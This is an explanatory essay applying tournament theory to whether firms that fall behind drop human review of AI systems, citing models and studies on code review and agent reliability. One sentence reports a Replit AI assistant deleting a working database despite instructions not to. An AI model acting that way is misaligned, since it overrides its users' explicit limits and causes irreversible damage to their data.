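# Do competitors who fall behind hand riskier decisions to AI? Tournament theory and the evidence

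## The claim, and the tournament model it comes from

A rank-order tournament is a contest whose prizes depend on who finishes ahead of whom, not by how much. Promotions inside a company often work this way, as do patent races, elections and the year-end tables that investors read before picking a fund. Tournament theory, the branch of economics that studies such contests, dates from the early 1980s. One of its results is that a competitor who is behind can gain from a gamble that lowers its expected performance, because losing badly is little worse than losing narrowly. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), this result suggests that companies, funds and armed forces that trail their rivals will hand riskier decisions to AI systems, and drop the human checks on those systems, for a chance to catch up.

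Suppose two investment funds are competing for the top place in their category, and by September one expects to finish the year ten percentage points behind the other. The trailing fund's manager uses an AI system that proposes trades, and an analyst reviews each proposal before the trade is made. If the manager removed this review, the system would trade more often and take more unusual positions, and some mistakes the analyst would have caught would get through. The fund's average return might well fall. But a manager who is going to finish second anyway loses little by finishing twenty-five points behind instead of ten, and the unusual positions might just pay off. Real investors do reward rank in roughly this way. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) found markedly larger inflows to funds in the top fifth of their category.

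The leader is the fund that is ahead, and the follower is the other one. The gap is the leader's expected result minus the follower's when both play safe, here ten points. Delegation means letting an AI or other automated system make decisions that a person used to make. Oversight means that people review or test a system, or can stop it, before or while it acts. Either can change without the other. A bank that lets software approve loans delegates a lot, but it also keeps a lot of oversight if it tested the software at length and has an engineer on duty who can switch it off. The fund manager who removes the analyst delegates the final decision and gives up oversight at the same time.

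It also matters who gets hurt if the unreviewed trades lose money. The risk is private if only the fund and its manager suffer, and shared if the harm also reaches rivals or the public. Fund trading can produce both kinds of risk. Chen and colleagues mention the allegation that a single mutual fund set off the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, by selling a large number of futures contracts.

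The claim that followers hand riskier decisions to AI is really four claims, and a person could accept any one of them and doubt the next:

1. Being behind makes variance attractive, variance being how widely a competitor's possible results spread around their average.
2. Dropping oversight of AI supplies variance.
3. Competitors who are behind in fact drop it.
4. They do so more than leaders do.

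Given some assumptions about the prizes, tournament theory can establish that a competitor who is behind will prefer more variance. Whether removing oversight adds that variance depends on the AI systems and the people who check them. If the analyst only ever removed blunders, a fund without the analyst gets more bad results and no more good ones, so it is no more likely to catch up.

A competitor's choices are harder to observe than its results. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied weightlifting, where athletes must announce each weight before attempting it, so the risk is recorded whether or not the lift succeeds. A company that stops reviewing what its AI system does seldom announces it, and outsiders are likely to learn of the risk mainly when something goes wrong. It is also easy to forget to compare firms that are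 behind with those that lead. If every firm in an industry drops review, competition may be the cause, but being behind is not.

### Paying by rank

Tournament theory began as an account of wages. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) tried to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, when the person's skill is about the same as the day before. They argued that the president's salary is a prize, which makes everyone lower down work harder while they can still win it, so it need not match what the president produces.

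An employer might prefer prizes to paying for output because output can be expensive to measure. A salesman's sales are easy to count, and salesmen typically earn piece rates. It is much more expensive to measure what each candidate for chief executive would add to the firm's profits, but a board can usually say which of two candidates did better in their last posts. Ranking also cancels out luck that affects everyone. A bad year for the firm lowers both contestants' output without changing their order, so workers who dislike risk avoid a swing in income that they didn't cause.

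The model has two workers of equal ability. Each produces an output q = μ + ε, where μ is the worker's average output and ε is luck, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Workers can raise μ through effort or training, at a cost C(μ), and each further unit costs more than the last. The employer announces a winner's prize W₁ and a loser's prize W₂ in advance, and the worker with the higher output receives W₁, however small the margin.

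A worker who adds one unit of effort becomes a little more likely to win. How much more depends on how often luck brings the two outputs close together, because only in a close contest does one unit change the order. Write f(0) for the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the two workers' luck. When both choose the same effort, as equal workers do in equilibrium, each goes on adding effort until the cost of a further unit equals the extra chance of winning multiplied by what winning is worth:

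C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × f(0)

Only the gap between the prizes appears on the right-hand side, so raising both prizes by the same amount makes the contest more attractive to enter but doesn't change anyone's effort once they are in it. Lazear and Rosen show that when workers are risk-neutral, competing employers will settle on a prize gap that produces the same effort as an efficient piece rate.

Luck weakens the incentive. If each worker's luck follows a normal distribution, f(0) equals 1/(2σ√π). When σ is 5, one extra unit of effort raises a worker's chance of winning from 50% to between 55% and 56%. When σ is 15, it raises the chance to just under 52%. An employer who wants the same effort in a noisier contest has to widen the prize gap in proportion to σ. But some luck is necessary. When there is almost none, a tiny amount of extra effort decides the winner, so each worker keeps wanting to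 work slightly harder than the other, and no stable pair of efforts exists. When a stable pair does exist, the two workers try equally hard, so the winner is determined by luck and each worker wins half the time.

The two workers in this model start level and commit themselves once, so neither ever has a decision left to make after falling behind. Lazear and Rosen also note that workers can't choose σ, the spread of luck, and that those who dislike risk would tend to be too cautious if they could. Their paper describes the contest and the reason for holding it, but taken alone it is no evidence that competitors who fall behind take risks.

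### Choosing the spread

The wage model becomes a theory of gambling when competitors learn their interim rank, that is, their position partway through, and can then choose how widely their remaining results will spread. Chen and colleagues credit Bronars, in a 1987 working paper called *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments*, with first noting that when there are two competitors, the leader has an incentive to reduce risk and the follower has an incentive to increase it. Anderson (2011), in *Ranking games and gambling*, explains that this is because rank depends only on which competitor has the better result, not on the size of the gap between them.

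Chen and colleagues prove the two-competitor result for any distribution of scores that is symmetric, continuous and single-peaked, provided there is a limit on the risk a competitor can take. The leader takes no risk and the follower takes the maximum. If the leader added a coin toss that moved its score up or down by the same amount, it would beat some follower scores that would have just beaten it, but lose to some that would have just fallen short. The follower's scores cluster around a lower average, so they fall just short more often than they just succeed, and the toss would lose the leader more contests than it won. The follower benefits from risk because it loses if its score stays where it is.

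With normal distributions the size of the effect is easy to work out. Let the leader's result have a standard deviation of s_L and the follower's s_F, let the gap be g, and let the two results be independent. The follower wins when its result minus the leader's comes out above zero. That difference is itself normal, with an average of −g and a variance of s_L² + s_F², so

probability that the follower wins = Φ(−g / √(s_L² + s_F²))

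where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The follower can improve its chance by shrinking g, which means getting better, or by enlarging the quantity under the square root, which means only getting less predictable. A very large spread pushes the fraction towards zero and the probability towards one half. It can go no higher by this route: even unlimited risk, as Chen and colleagues point out, gives the follower an even chance and no more.

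Take the two funds, with g = 10, and suppose that each has a spread (a standard deviation) of 5 points.

| Follower's spread | Leader's spread | Follower wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8% |
| 15 | 5 | 26% |
| 15 | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 0 | 2% |
| 5 | 15 | 26% |
| 15 | 15 | 32% |

If the follower triples its own spread, its chance of winning rises from about 8% to about 26%, even though its average result does not improve. The gamble would still be worthwhile if it lowered that average by anything less than about 12 points. A drop of that size would widen the gap from 10 to about 22.4 and bring the chance of winning back down to 8%.

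The number of points a follower would give up for the same gamble grows in proportion to the gap, from about 2.5 when 2 points behind to almost 25 when 20 points behind. But the gamble raises the chance of winning most at a gap somewhere between 2 and 30 points, when the follower is clearly behind but can still catch up. At a gap of 2 it raises that chance from 39% to 45%, and at a gap of 30 from practically nothing to 3%.

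The leader has the opposite incentive. If it tripled its spread while the follower played safe, its chance of winning would drop from 92% to 74%. It would give up nearly 3 points of its average to remove its spread altogether. Once the follower has gambled, removing that spread is worth only about half a point to the leader, because most of the uncertainty now comes from the follower.

Real data showing that followers take more risk than leaders therefore fit two explanations equally well. The followers may have gambled, or the leaders may have grown cautious while the followers carried on as before. Chen and colleagues interpret mutual funds' behaviour in the second way.

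In the two-person model in *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback* (Lee and Wang, 2012), the choice of a risky tactic follows directly from the probabilities of winning and losing, whatever the player's taste for risk. The gap between contestants may also reflect ability rather than luck, in which case the prediction is that more able contestants choose less risky strategies. Knoeber and Thurman (1994), in *Testing the Theory of Tournaments*, tested that prediction on contract growers of broiler chickens, whose pay depended on their performance relative to one another.

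### Variance, speed and carelessness

A follower might also remove the analyst to save time, rather than to increase its spread. Suppose that trading without review adds 3 points to a fund's average and leaves its spread at 5. The follower's chance of winning then rises from 8% to 16%. If the leader alone removes its analyst, its chance of losing falls from 8% to 3%. Both funds therefore have a reason to drop oversight if it makes them faster, but the leader has a reason to keep it if dropping it only adds variance. Even so, followers dropping review somewhat more often than leaders could still be due to haste, because in this example speed improves the follower's chances more than the leader's. It would be better evidence for the tournament account if a leader refused a faster and more erratic system that the follower accepted.

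A third possibility is carelessness. Bad management may cause a company both to fall behind and to skip its reviews, so the company would look like a follower that is gambling even though it never weighed a gamble. To tell these cases apart, we need to know something about why the company dropped the review, and preferably whether it reviewed more when it was ahead.

### What the result depends on

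The formula holds effort fixed, so competitors choose only how widely their results spread. *Risk Taking in Winner-Take-All Competition* (Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck, 2008) calls the effect of risk on the chance of winning the "likelihood effect", and finds that it makes the stronger player prefer low risk when effort does not react to the level of risk. When effort does react, this preference can disappear. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) cites a 2002 result by Hvide in which two rational players both choose high risk and then both work less, because effort matters less in a noisy contest.

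The gambles also have to be independent. *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, by Nieken and Sliwka, allows for any degree of correlation between two risky strategies and finds that the choice of risk depends crucially on that correlation, as well as on the size of the lead. If the leader can copy the follower's gamble exactly, both gain or lose the same amount, the gap stays at 10, and the follower is certain to lose. A follower therefore wants a gamble that its rival is not already taking. This could matter for AI, because two competitors who run the same system without review may make many of the same mistakes.

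The model also simplifies by assuming two competitors and symmetrical results. With three or more competitors, Chen and colleagues find that the followers still take as much risk as they can, but the leader cuts its risk only if its lead is large. Real gambles also need not have symmetrical results. In Anderson's model, where players repeatedly decide whether to gamble and see only their own score, they end up with a good chance of a modest gain and a small chance of a disastrous loss. A system that usually works well unreviewed but occasionally fails badly would produce a similar pattern of results, which a normal curve would describe poorly.

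The last two assumptions concern money, and the model's result depends heavily on them. The first is that competitors are paid only for their rank. Fund managers typically earn a percentage of the assets they manage, so a loss of 12 points hurts them at any rank. Chen and colleagues leave this out of their model to keep it simple, but it can have a large effect. If winning is worth 100 and each point of average result adds 1, the follower in the worked example will give up just under 7 points for the gamble, instead of 12.

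The model also assumes that a competitor whose gamble fails only loses the contest, and doesn't face dismissal, bankruptcy or a lawsuit. Suppose the prize is still 100 and the gamble leaves the follower's average unchanged. The extra chance of winning is worth about 18 to the follower. If the gamble also carries a one-in-ten chance of a separate loss of 200, the expected loss is 20, and a follower who bears all of it declines the gamble. If the public bears half, the follower's expected loss is 10 and it goes ahead. The public bears the other 10 and gets nothing in return, and the follower's gain of 18 comes out of the leader's expected winnings.

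## Conditions under which the competitor behind does not choose risk

In the basic model, the follower takes as much risk as it can and the leader takes none. The model assumes that effort is fixed, each competitor chooses only once, their gambles are independent, there is a single prize, and both know who is ahead. Economists have dropped each of these assumptions in at least one other model. In some of those models, the follower plays safe or stops trying. In others, the leader gambles as much as the follower, which counts equally against the claim that falling behind causes the risk.

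### When risk changes how hard competitors work

Risk affects how hard competitors work, as well as who wins. In Hvide's 2002 model, two equal rivals, neither of them behind, both choose maximum risk so that they can exert minimum effort. Kräkel (2007), in *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, compares this to collusion, because each player still wins half the time and both avoid working hard. A bigger prize for winning doesn't change the prediction, according to *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024).

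Kräkel and Sliwka (2001), in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, gave one of the two players an advantage, which can stand for greater ability or for an existing lead. Each player chooses a low or a high spread, sees what the other chose, and then decides how hard to work, at a cost of ½c × effort². Write V for the variance of the difference between their results, which is s_L² + s_F² when the two are independent. In equilibrium both players make the same effort:

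effort = ((W₁ − W₂) / c) × φ(g / √V) / √V

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. This is Lazear and Rosen's rule again, with the density of luck taken at the gap g instead of at zero. Effort is highest when V equals g². In a close contest, therefore, more risk reduces effort, as it does in Hvide's model. When one player is far ahead, more risk increases effort. A lopsided contest with little luck in it gives neither side much reason to try, but extra luck brings the follower back into contention, and then the leader has to work too.

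A follower that is far behind now has a reason not to gamble: the gamble improves its chance of winning, but it also starts an expensive fight. If each player can choose a spread of 5 or 15 points, Kräkel and Sliwka's conditions give three ranges:

- At gaps below about 10 points, the follower always gambles. The leader gambles too if the prize is large relative to the cost of effort.
- Between about 10 and 18 points, a small prize produces the familiar pattern of a safe leader and a gambling follower. With a large prize, either both gamble or both play safe.
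- Above about 18 points, the leader always plays safe. The follower gambles unless the prize is very large relative to the cost of effort.

The leader can choose to gamble even with ordinary numbers. Suppose the gap is 2 points and the difference between the prizes is 100 times c. Once the follower has gambled, gambling as well lowers the leader's chance of winning from 55.0% to 53.8%. The leader still gambles because it then exerts less effort, which saves it about 1.4% of the prize.

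A cautious follower is much harder to get from the model. At a gap of 20 points, the follower prefers low risk only if the difference between the prizes exceeds about 1,580 times c. Kräkel gives a condition that guarantees a stable pair of efforts, but with these spreads it holds only when the prize difference is no more than about 207 times c. At 1,580 times c, a follower that had gambled would do better making no effort than making the effort the formula gives. The model therefore supports the prediction of gambling leaders in close contests more strongly than that of cautious followers in lopsided ones.

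Kräkel gives a different reason why a follower might avoid risk. His two players are equally able, but one gains less from winning, so it puts in less effort and usually loses. Extra risk changes the two players' efforts by different amounts, and it can widen the gap in effort so much that the follower wins less often. A follower that can choose only between a low and a high level of risk may then prefer the low one. If it can choose any level, it chooses the highest, because a contest decided purely by luck gives it an even chance of winning without any effort.

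These results also depend on the shape of the gamble. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) compares a distribution in which luck clusters near its average with one in which it clusters at two extremes and has three times the variance. With a single prize and two or three equal players, effort is the same under both distributions. With four or more players, they exert less effort under the lower-variance distribution. So competitors cannot always reduce their effort by making a contest more variable.

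Competitors may also be wrong about who is ahead. In *Less Risk, More Effort*, Jacober and Santos-Pinto model two equally able players who each overestimate their own ability and so believe they are the favourite. Each player has a reason to take more risk, which saves effort, and a reason to take less, which protects the lead it thinks it has. Both gamble if they are slightly overconfident, but if they are very overconfident, both play safe and may work harder than players who judge their ability correctly. The results also hold when the players' abilities differ or only one is overconfident. A follower that wrongly believes it is ahead can therefore behave like a leader, so researchers testing whether followers gamble need to know who each competitor thought was ahead.

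### Repeated choices and giving up

A follower with several rounds left can see the result of one gamble before deciding whether to take another. For example, a follower 10 points behind a leader whose result does not vary wins 25% of the time with a single gamble that has a spread of 15. With two such gambles, it wins 32% of the time if it commits to both in advance, and 39% if it can stop once it is ahead, provided the old leader does not then start gambling.

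The old leader would have the same reason to gamble. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, studied a race without a fixed end in which both firms keep choosing between a safe and a risky technology. He found conditions under which the leader picks the safe one and the follower the risky one. Axel Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for Broke or Play It Safe?*, found that patient rivals take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. Under a further condition, both take risks while they are nearly level, and one soon gains a clear lead. The basic result therefore mostly holds when firms choose repeatedly, though here too a leader with a small lead may gamble.

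When progress takes effort, the size of the gap also affects how hard competitors work. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) modelled a multi-step race in which the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. A follower that drops far behind largely gives up, which economists call the discouragement effect. In *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013) compare this with the motive to gamble. An early win makes the rest of the contest worth more to the leader, who may then try harder, while the follower may take more risk at the final stage because it has "nothing to lose".

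Under Kräkel and Sliwka's formula, effort falls quickly as the gap between the competitors widens. If both spreads are 5, effort at a gap of 10 points is 37% of what it would be in a level contest, and at a gap of 20 it is 2%. The follower can restore some of that effort by taking more risk. If it raises its spread to 15 at a gap of 20, it becomes worthwhile for both sides to work about eleven times as hard as before.

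Whether a discouraged follower gambles depends largely on what the gamble costs. Suppose winning is worth 100. A gamble that raises the spread of outcomes from 5 to 15 is worth about 18 to a follower that is 10 points behind, but only about 3 to one that is 30 points behind. The follower 30 points behind would not pay 5 to develop an untested product, but it would take the same gamble if it were free. Removing a human reviewer usually saves money, so even a competitor that has stopped investing could afford to do it. It might then do so only to save money, with no hope of catching up.

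### When the leader can copy the gamble

The basic formula adds the two variances because it treats the gambles as independent. If they have a correlation of ρ, which runs from −1 to 1, the variance of the difference between the two results is

V = s_L² + s_F² − 2ρ·s_L·s_F

When the two competitors' gambles are positively correlated, the gap between them varies less, so the follower is less likely to overtake the leader. If both spreads are 15 and the gap is 10, the follower wins 32% of the time with independent gambles, 25% at a correlation of 0.5, and 7% at 0.9. At a correlation of 1, where the follower copies the leader's gamble exactly, it never wins.

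If the leader can see the follower's gamble and choose how much of a similar gamble to take, its best choice is s_L = ρ·s_F. When the correlation ρ is 0.8 and the follower's spread s_F is 15, the leader should take on a spread of 12. The follower's chance of winning is then 13%, compared with 25% if the leader took no risk. In a two-boat sailing race, the leading crew does much the same when it turns each time its rival turns, so that both boats meet the same wind. An observer who measured only how much risk each side took would see the leader gambling almost as heavily as the follower, although the leader was trying to protect its position.

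Copying is harder when both sides have to choose at once, as in Nieken and Sliwka's analysis, where two players each pick a safe or a risky strategy without seeing the other's choice. In the worked example, safe play has no spread, the gamble has a spread of 15, and the gap stays at 10. If the correlation between the two gambles' results is below one half, the follower always gambles and the leader always plays safe. Above one half, the difference between the players' results varies less when both gamble than when only one does, so the leader wants to match the follower's choice and the follower wants to choose differently.

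No fixed pair of choices is stable in that case, because one side would always want to switch. Each has to be unpredictable, as in matching pennies. At a correlation of 0.8, each gambles about 70% of the time and the follower wins 18% of contests. At a correlation of 1, each gambles half the time and the follower wins 13%. The leader gambles as often as the follower throughout this range.

Nieken and Sliwka also ran their contest as a laboratory experiment, and report that subjects mostly behaved as the model predicted. This is some evidence that people notice the correlation between their gambles and a rival's when it is obvious, as in a simple game. Firms seldom know how closely their gambles resemble their rivals', so the result may not apply to them.

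### Prizes and limits on losses

With more than two contestants, the prizes for the middle places also matter. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) models contestants who all have the same average result but can choose any distribution of possible results around it, provided that none falls below zero. The paper measures both the spread and the skew of the results. Positive skew means many poor results and a few very good ones, while negative skew means many decent results and a few very bad ones.

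In equilibrium, the expected reward rises in a straight line with the result. If it rose more steeply somewhere, contestants would bet on reaching the higher results until the advantage disappeared. For contestants with an average of 10, this gives:

| Contest | Range of results | Median result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 contestants, 1 winner | 0 to 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 3 contestants, 1 winner | 0 to 30 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
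| 10 contestants, 1 winner | 0 to 100 | 0.2 | 20.6 |
| 3 contestants, equal prizes for all but the last | 0 to 15 | 11.25 | 4.5 |

With ten equally able contestants and one winner, half of all results are almost zero. Fang and colleagues prove that, for a given number of contestants, a single prize for the winner produces the widest spread of results and the most positive skew. Giving the same prize to everyone except the last-place contestant produces the narrowest spread and the most negative skew.

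Fang and colleagues tested the model with software that let subjects draw their own distribution of results, so the researchers could see the risk each subject chose instead of inferring it from outcomes. As predicted, both spread and skew increased when rewards at the top were steeper and when contestants were added without adding winners. The model also predicted that increasing contestants and prizes in proportion would widen the spread. The experiment found no evidence of this, although results bunched together more, as the model also predicts. Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016), in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, likewise found in an experiment that people took more risk when a smaller proportion of them could win.

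Flatter prizes usually reduce gambling, but the effect depends on which prizes change. Suppose three contestants compete for prizes of 100, 20 and 0. If 10 is moved from the first prize to the last, the first prize is worth 80 more than the last, and the second only 10 more. The winner's share of the total gains over last place rises from 83% to 89%, and contestants will take more risk. Adding a fine of 20 for finishing last to the original prizes lowers that share to 75%, because avoiding last place is worth more, and contestants will take less risk.

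When there are only two competitors, a follower that cares only about rank will gamble however small the difference between the prizes is. Shrinking that difference discourages gambling only if the follower also values its absolute result. The last section's follower, which earned 100 for winning and 1 for each point, would sacrifice just under 7 points for its gamble. If the prize fell to 50, it would sacrifice just under 5.

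Fang and colleagues' model assumes that all contestants are equally able, so it can show how much everyone gambles but not whether those who are behind gamble more. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Lowering the bar and limiting the field*, consider strong and weak contestants who know their own ability but not their rivals'. They argue that large rewards and a low chance of winning encourage risk-taking, particularly by weaker contestants. An organiser who wants the best people may therefore select equally good ones with a less demanding contest. For example, a university with many more applicants than places can approve more applicants than it can admit and choose among them by lottery. This reduces risk-taking without lowering the average quality of those admitted.

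Limiting losses, rather than changing prizes, can increase effort without stopping contestants from gambling. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2022) studies identical contestants who choose their effort and can then add any fair bet, one that leaves their average unchanged, so long as the result stays at or above zero. Under this "stop-loss" restriction, which Hvide's model lacks, contestants work because effort gives them more to bet with. If cost equals the square of effort, the paper's formulas imply that with six or more contestants, average effort is higher than in a contest decided by effort alone. Raising the minimum result above zero can increase effort further, up to the point where contestants would rather not take part.

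A loss limit also restricts a follower's chance of winning. Suppose a follower is 10 points behind a leader whose result is certain, and it makes a fair bet that either gains just over 10 points or loses a fixed amount. If it can lose 40 points, it can win the contest about 80% of the time. With a limit of 10 points it wins about half the time, and with a limit of 2 points about 17%. The basic model capped the follower's chance at one half because its gambles were symmetrical. A follower can exceed that cap by risking a rare, large loss for a likely, small gain, but a loss limit rules out such bets.

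### Targets, ruin and threat

The competitors described so far compare themselves with a rival and work out their chances of winning. Real competitors often have other targets. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024) lists studies in which golfers measure themselves against par and marathon runners against round finishing times. Similarly, a company could be well ahead of its rivals and still fall short of its own sales target.

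March and Shapira (1992), in *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention*, built a model around two reference points. The first is the aspiration level, which is the result a manager regards as success, and the second is the point at which the manager's resources run out and the organisation fails. In the model, managers who focus on the aspiration level take more risk the further results fall below it, while those who focus on survival take less risk as failure comes closer. Two managers in the same position can therefore make opposite choices, depending on which point they focus on.

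Managers of a firm that is behind may focus on catching up or on surviving. A wealthy company in second place is probably in no danger of failing, so its managers can concentrate on catching up. A follower that is running out of money may be more concerned with paying its staff next month. March and Shapira predict that a firm focused on survival will avoid risk. Pay by rank alone implies the opposite if bankruptcy is no worse for managers than finishing second, because a firm close to bankruptcy then has little to lose by gambling.

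Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that individuals, groups and organisations under threat tend to take in less information, concentrate control in fewer hands and fall back on what they already know how to do. If so, a company that feels threatened by a rival would be slow to hand decisions to an unfamiliar AI system. If it already relied on automation, though, the same rigidity could lead it to rely on automation more heavily and overlook warnings. That would be dangerous, but the company would not have chosen the extra risk in order to catch up.

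| Condition | Who gambles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals who also choose their effort | Both | Hvide |
| Small gap, and a large prize relative to the cost of effort | Both | Kräkel and Sliwka |
| One player gains less from winning, and only two levels of risk exist | The follower may play safe | Kräkel |
| Both players greatly overestimate themselves | Neither | Jacober and Santos-Pinto |
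| Patient rivals who choose repeatedly | The follower when far behind; sometimes both when nearly level | Anderson and Cabral |
| Correlated gambles | Depends on the correlation and the lead | Nieken and Sliwka |
| More contestants for the same number of winning places | Everyone, and more heavily | Fang and colleagues |
| A limit on losses | Everyone, but within the limit and while still working | Kim and colleagues |
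| Attention on survival when failure is near | The follower becomes cautious | March and Shapira |
| A sense of threat | The follower keeps to familiar methods | Staw, Sandelands and Dutton |

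## What dropping human review does to a competitor's chances

Tournament models take it for granted that a competitor who wants a gamble can find one. A follower that uses AI has an obvious candidate: it can stop checking what the AI does. This could have four effects:

1. The average result rises, because nobody waits for a reviewer or pays for one.
2. The spread widens, because more of the AI's surprises get through, good and bad.
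3. A rare, large loss becomes possible, because nobody is there to stop a serious mistake.
4. The competitor shares errors with its rivals, if their AI systems make the same mistakes.

Dropping human review is a gamble in the tournament sense only if it widens the spread of a competitor's results or adds a rare large loss. If it raises the average result, for example by speeding up decisions, the leader has a reason to drop review too. The gamble is worth less to the follower when both competitors' AI systems make the same errors.

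### What review costs and what it catches

Checking and redoing an AI system's work can use up most of the time the system saves. In *GDPval* (2025), which tested AI on tasks from professional jobs, experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work, at a cost of about $86. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses these timings to estimate how much GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, speeds up an expert's work. An expert working alone takes 404 minutes on average to do a task, while GPT-5 drafts it in about 4.5 minutes. If the expert reviews every draft, the work gets done at most 3.56 times as fast, and only 1.12 times as fast if the expert must also redo every draft that graders did not prefer to the expert's own version. Without review, the draft is ready about 90 times as fast.

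A saving of that size tempts competitors of any rank. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of code changes each engineer completed. By April 2026 the average engineer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The total number of changes had tripled, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The company is anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether it was ahead of or behind its rivals, but the volume of work is enough to explain the decline in human review.

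AI-written code may also take longer to review. At this company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion than other changes of the same size by the same author. They didn't go through more rounds of review, though *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more. Using AI for review doesn't seem to be enough to relieve the pressure. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that those who did so had no less difficulty keeping up.

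Elsewhere, too, people often leave AI-written code unreviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, receive no review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), however, found that people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and that the rate for AI-written changes was typically only 8 percentage points lower. This difference disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors skip review and that most people treat AI-written code like any other.

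It is harder to say what the missing reviews would have caught. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, and engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the company lost little ordinary quality, perhaps because many of its reviews had been approvals without comment. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. A study of a single company would also probably miss the risk of disaster, even if dropping review ruined one company in fifty each year.

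Dropping human review may also do less harm in software than in most other fields. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) documents from 52 professional fields. Each model made an edit and then reversed it, such as splitting a ledger into files by category and merging them again, so a perfect model would return the original document. After 20 unreviewed steps, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. In the programming language Python, 17 of the 19 models made no lasting errors, but the best model met the researchers' standard of 98% accuracy in only 11 of the 52 fields. Newer models have since replaced those three, but the result still suggests that dropping review can lower a competitor's average performance in one business and raise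 it in another.

### Spread and rare large losses

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new models.

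This variation mostly averages out over many small, independent tasks. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 such tasks in a year, and the agent has an 80% chance of completing each one. It will complete 800 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 13, so the company's yearly result hardly varies. The result would become much less predictable only if the AI handled a few very large tasks, repeated the same mistake across many small ones, or made one extremely expensive mistake.

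A manager can create large tasks by letting the AI work for longer between checks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task can be before an AI system's success rate falls to 80% or to 50%. A manager who moves the checkpoints further apart therefore moves from tasks the system usually completes towards tasks it completes half the time. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the chance of success on very long unreviewed tasks is largely unknown.

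The evidence for rare large losses consists mostly of simulations and individual incidents. In a simulated customer-service test, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents most often broke the rules by charging or refunding the wrong amount, and that severe violations were rare. They also mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a working database despite instructions not to. A person who had to approve each action would have had a chance to stop the deletion. No comparable figures show how often companies that drop review suffer such losses, and *GDPval* leaves the cost of catastrophic mistakes out of its estimates.

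These studies find many unexpectedly bad results but no unusually good ones that a reviewer would have blocked. If dropping review gives a follower any chance of a large gain, the gain probably comes from speed. The gamble then resembles the one in Anderson's model, which usually brings a small gain and occasionally a large loss.

### A game between two competitors

The following game is an illustration, and its numbers come from no study. The follower is 10 points behind. Each competitor decides whether to keep human review without knowing what the other has chosen. Keeping it leaves a competitor's result unchanged. Dropping it adds 12 points with probability 0.6 and subtracts 20 with probability 0.4, which lowers the average by 0.8 points. Each side's AI succeeds or fails independently, and only rank matters. The follower's chances of winning are:

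| | Leader keeps review | Leader drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Follower keeps review | 0% | 40% |
| Follower drops review | 60% | 24% |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If both competitors keep review, the follower does better by dropping it. The leader then does better by dropping it too, because this cuts the follower's chance of winning from 60% to 24%. The follower can then raise its chance to 40% by restoring review and hoping that the leader's AI fails. The leader can then safely restore review, so both are keeping it again and the follower has the same reason to drop it.

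In equilibrium each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options. If the leader drops review with probability q, the follower is indifferent when

0.4q = 0.6(1 − q) + 0.24q

which gives q ≈ 0.79. If the follower drops review with probability p, the leader is indifferent when

0.6p = 0.4(1 − p) + 0.24p

which gives p ≈ 0.53. The follower wins about 32% of the time.

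The leader therefore drops review more often than the follower, about 79% of the time compared with 53%. If the leader dropped review less often, the follower would do best to drop it every time, and the leader would then want to do the same. An observer who saw only these rates might conclude that being ahead makes competitors reckless.

The possible gain must also be larger than the gap. If the follower were 15 points behind, a gain of 12 would not be enough to overtake a leader that kept review, and neither side would have a reason to drop it.

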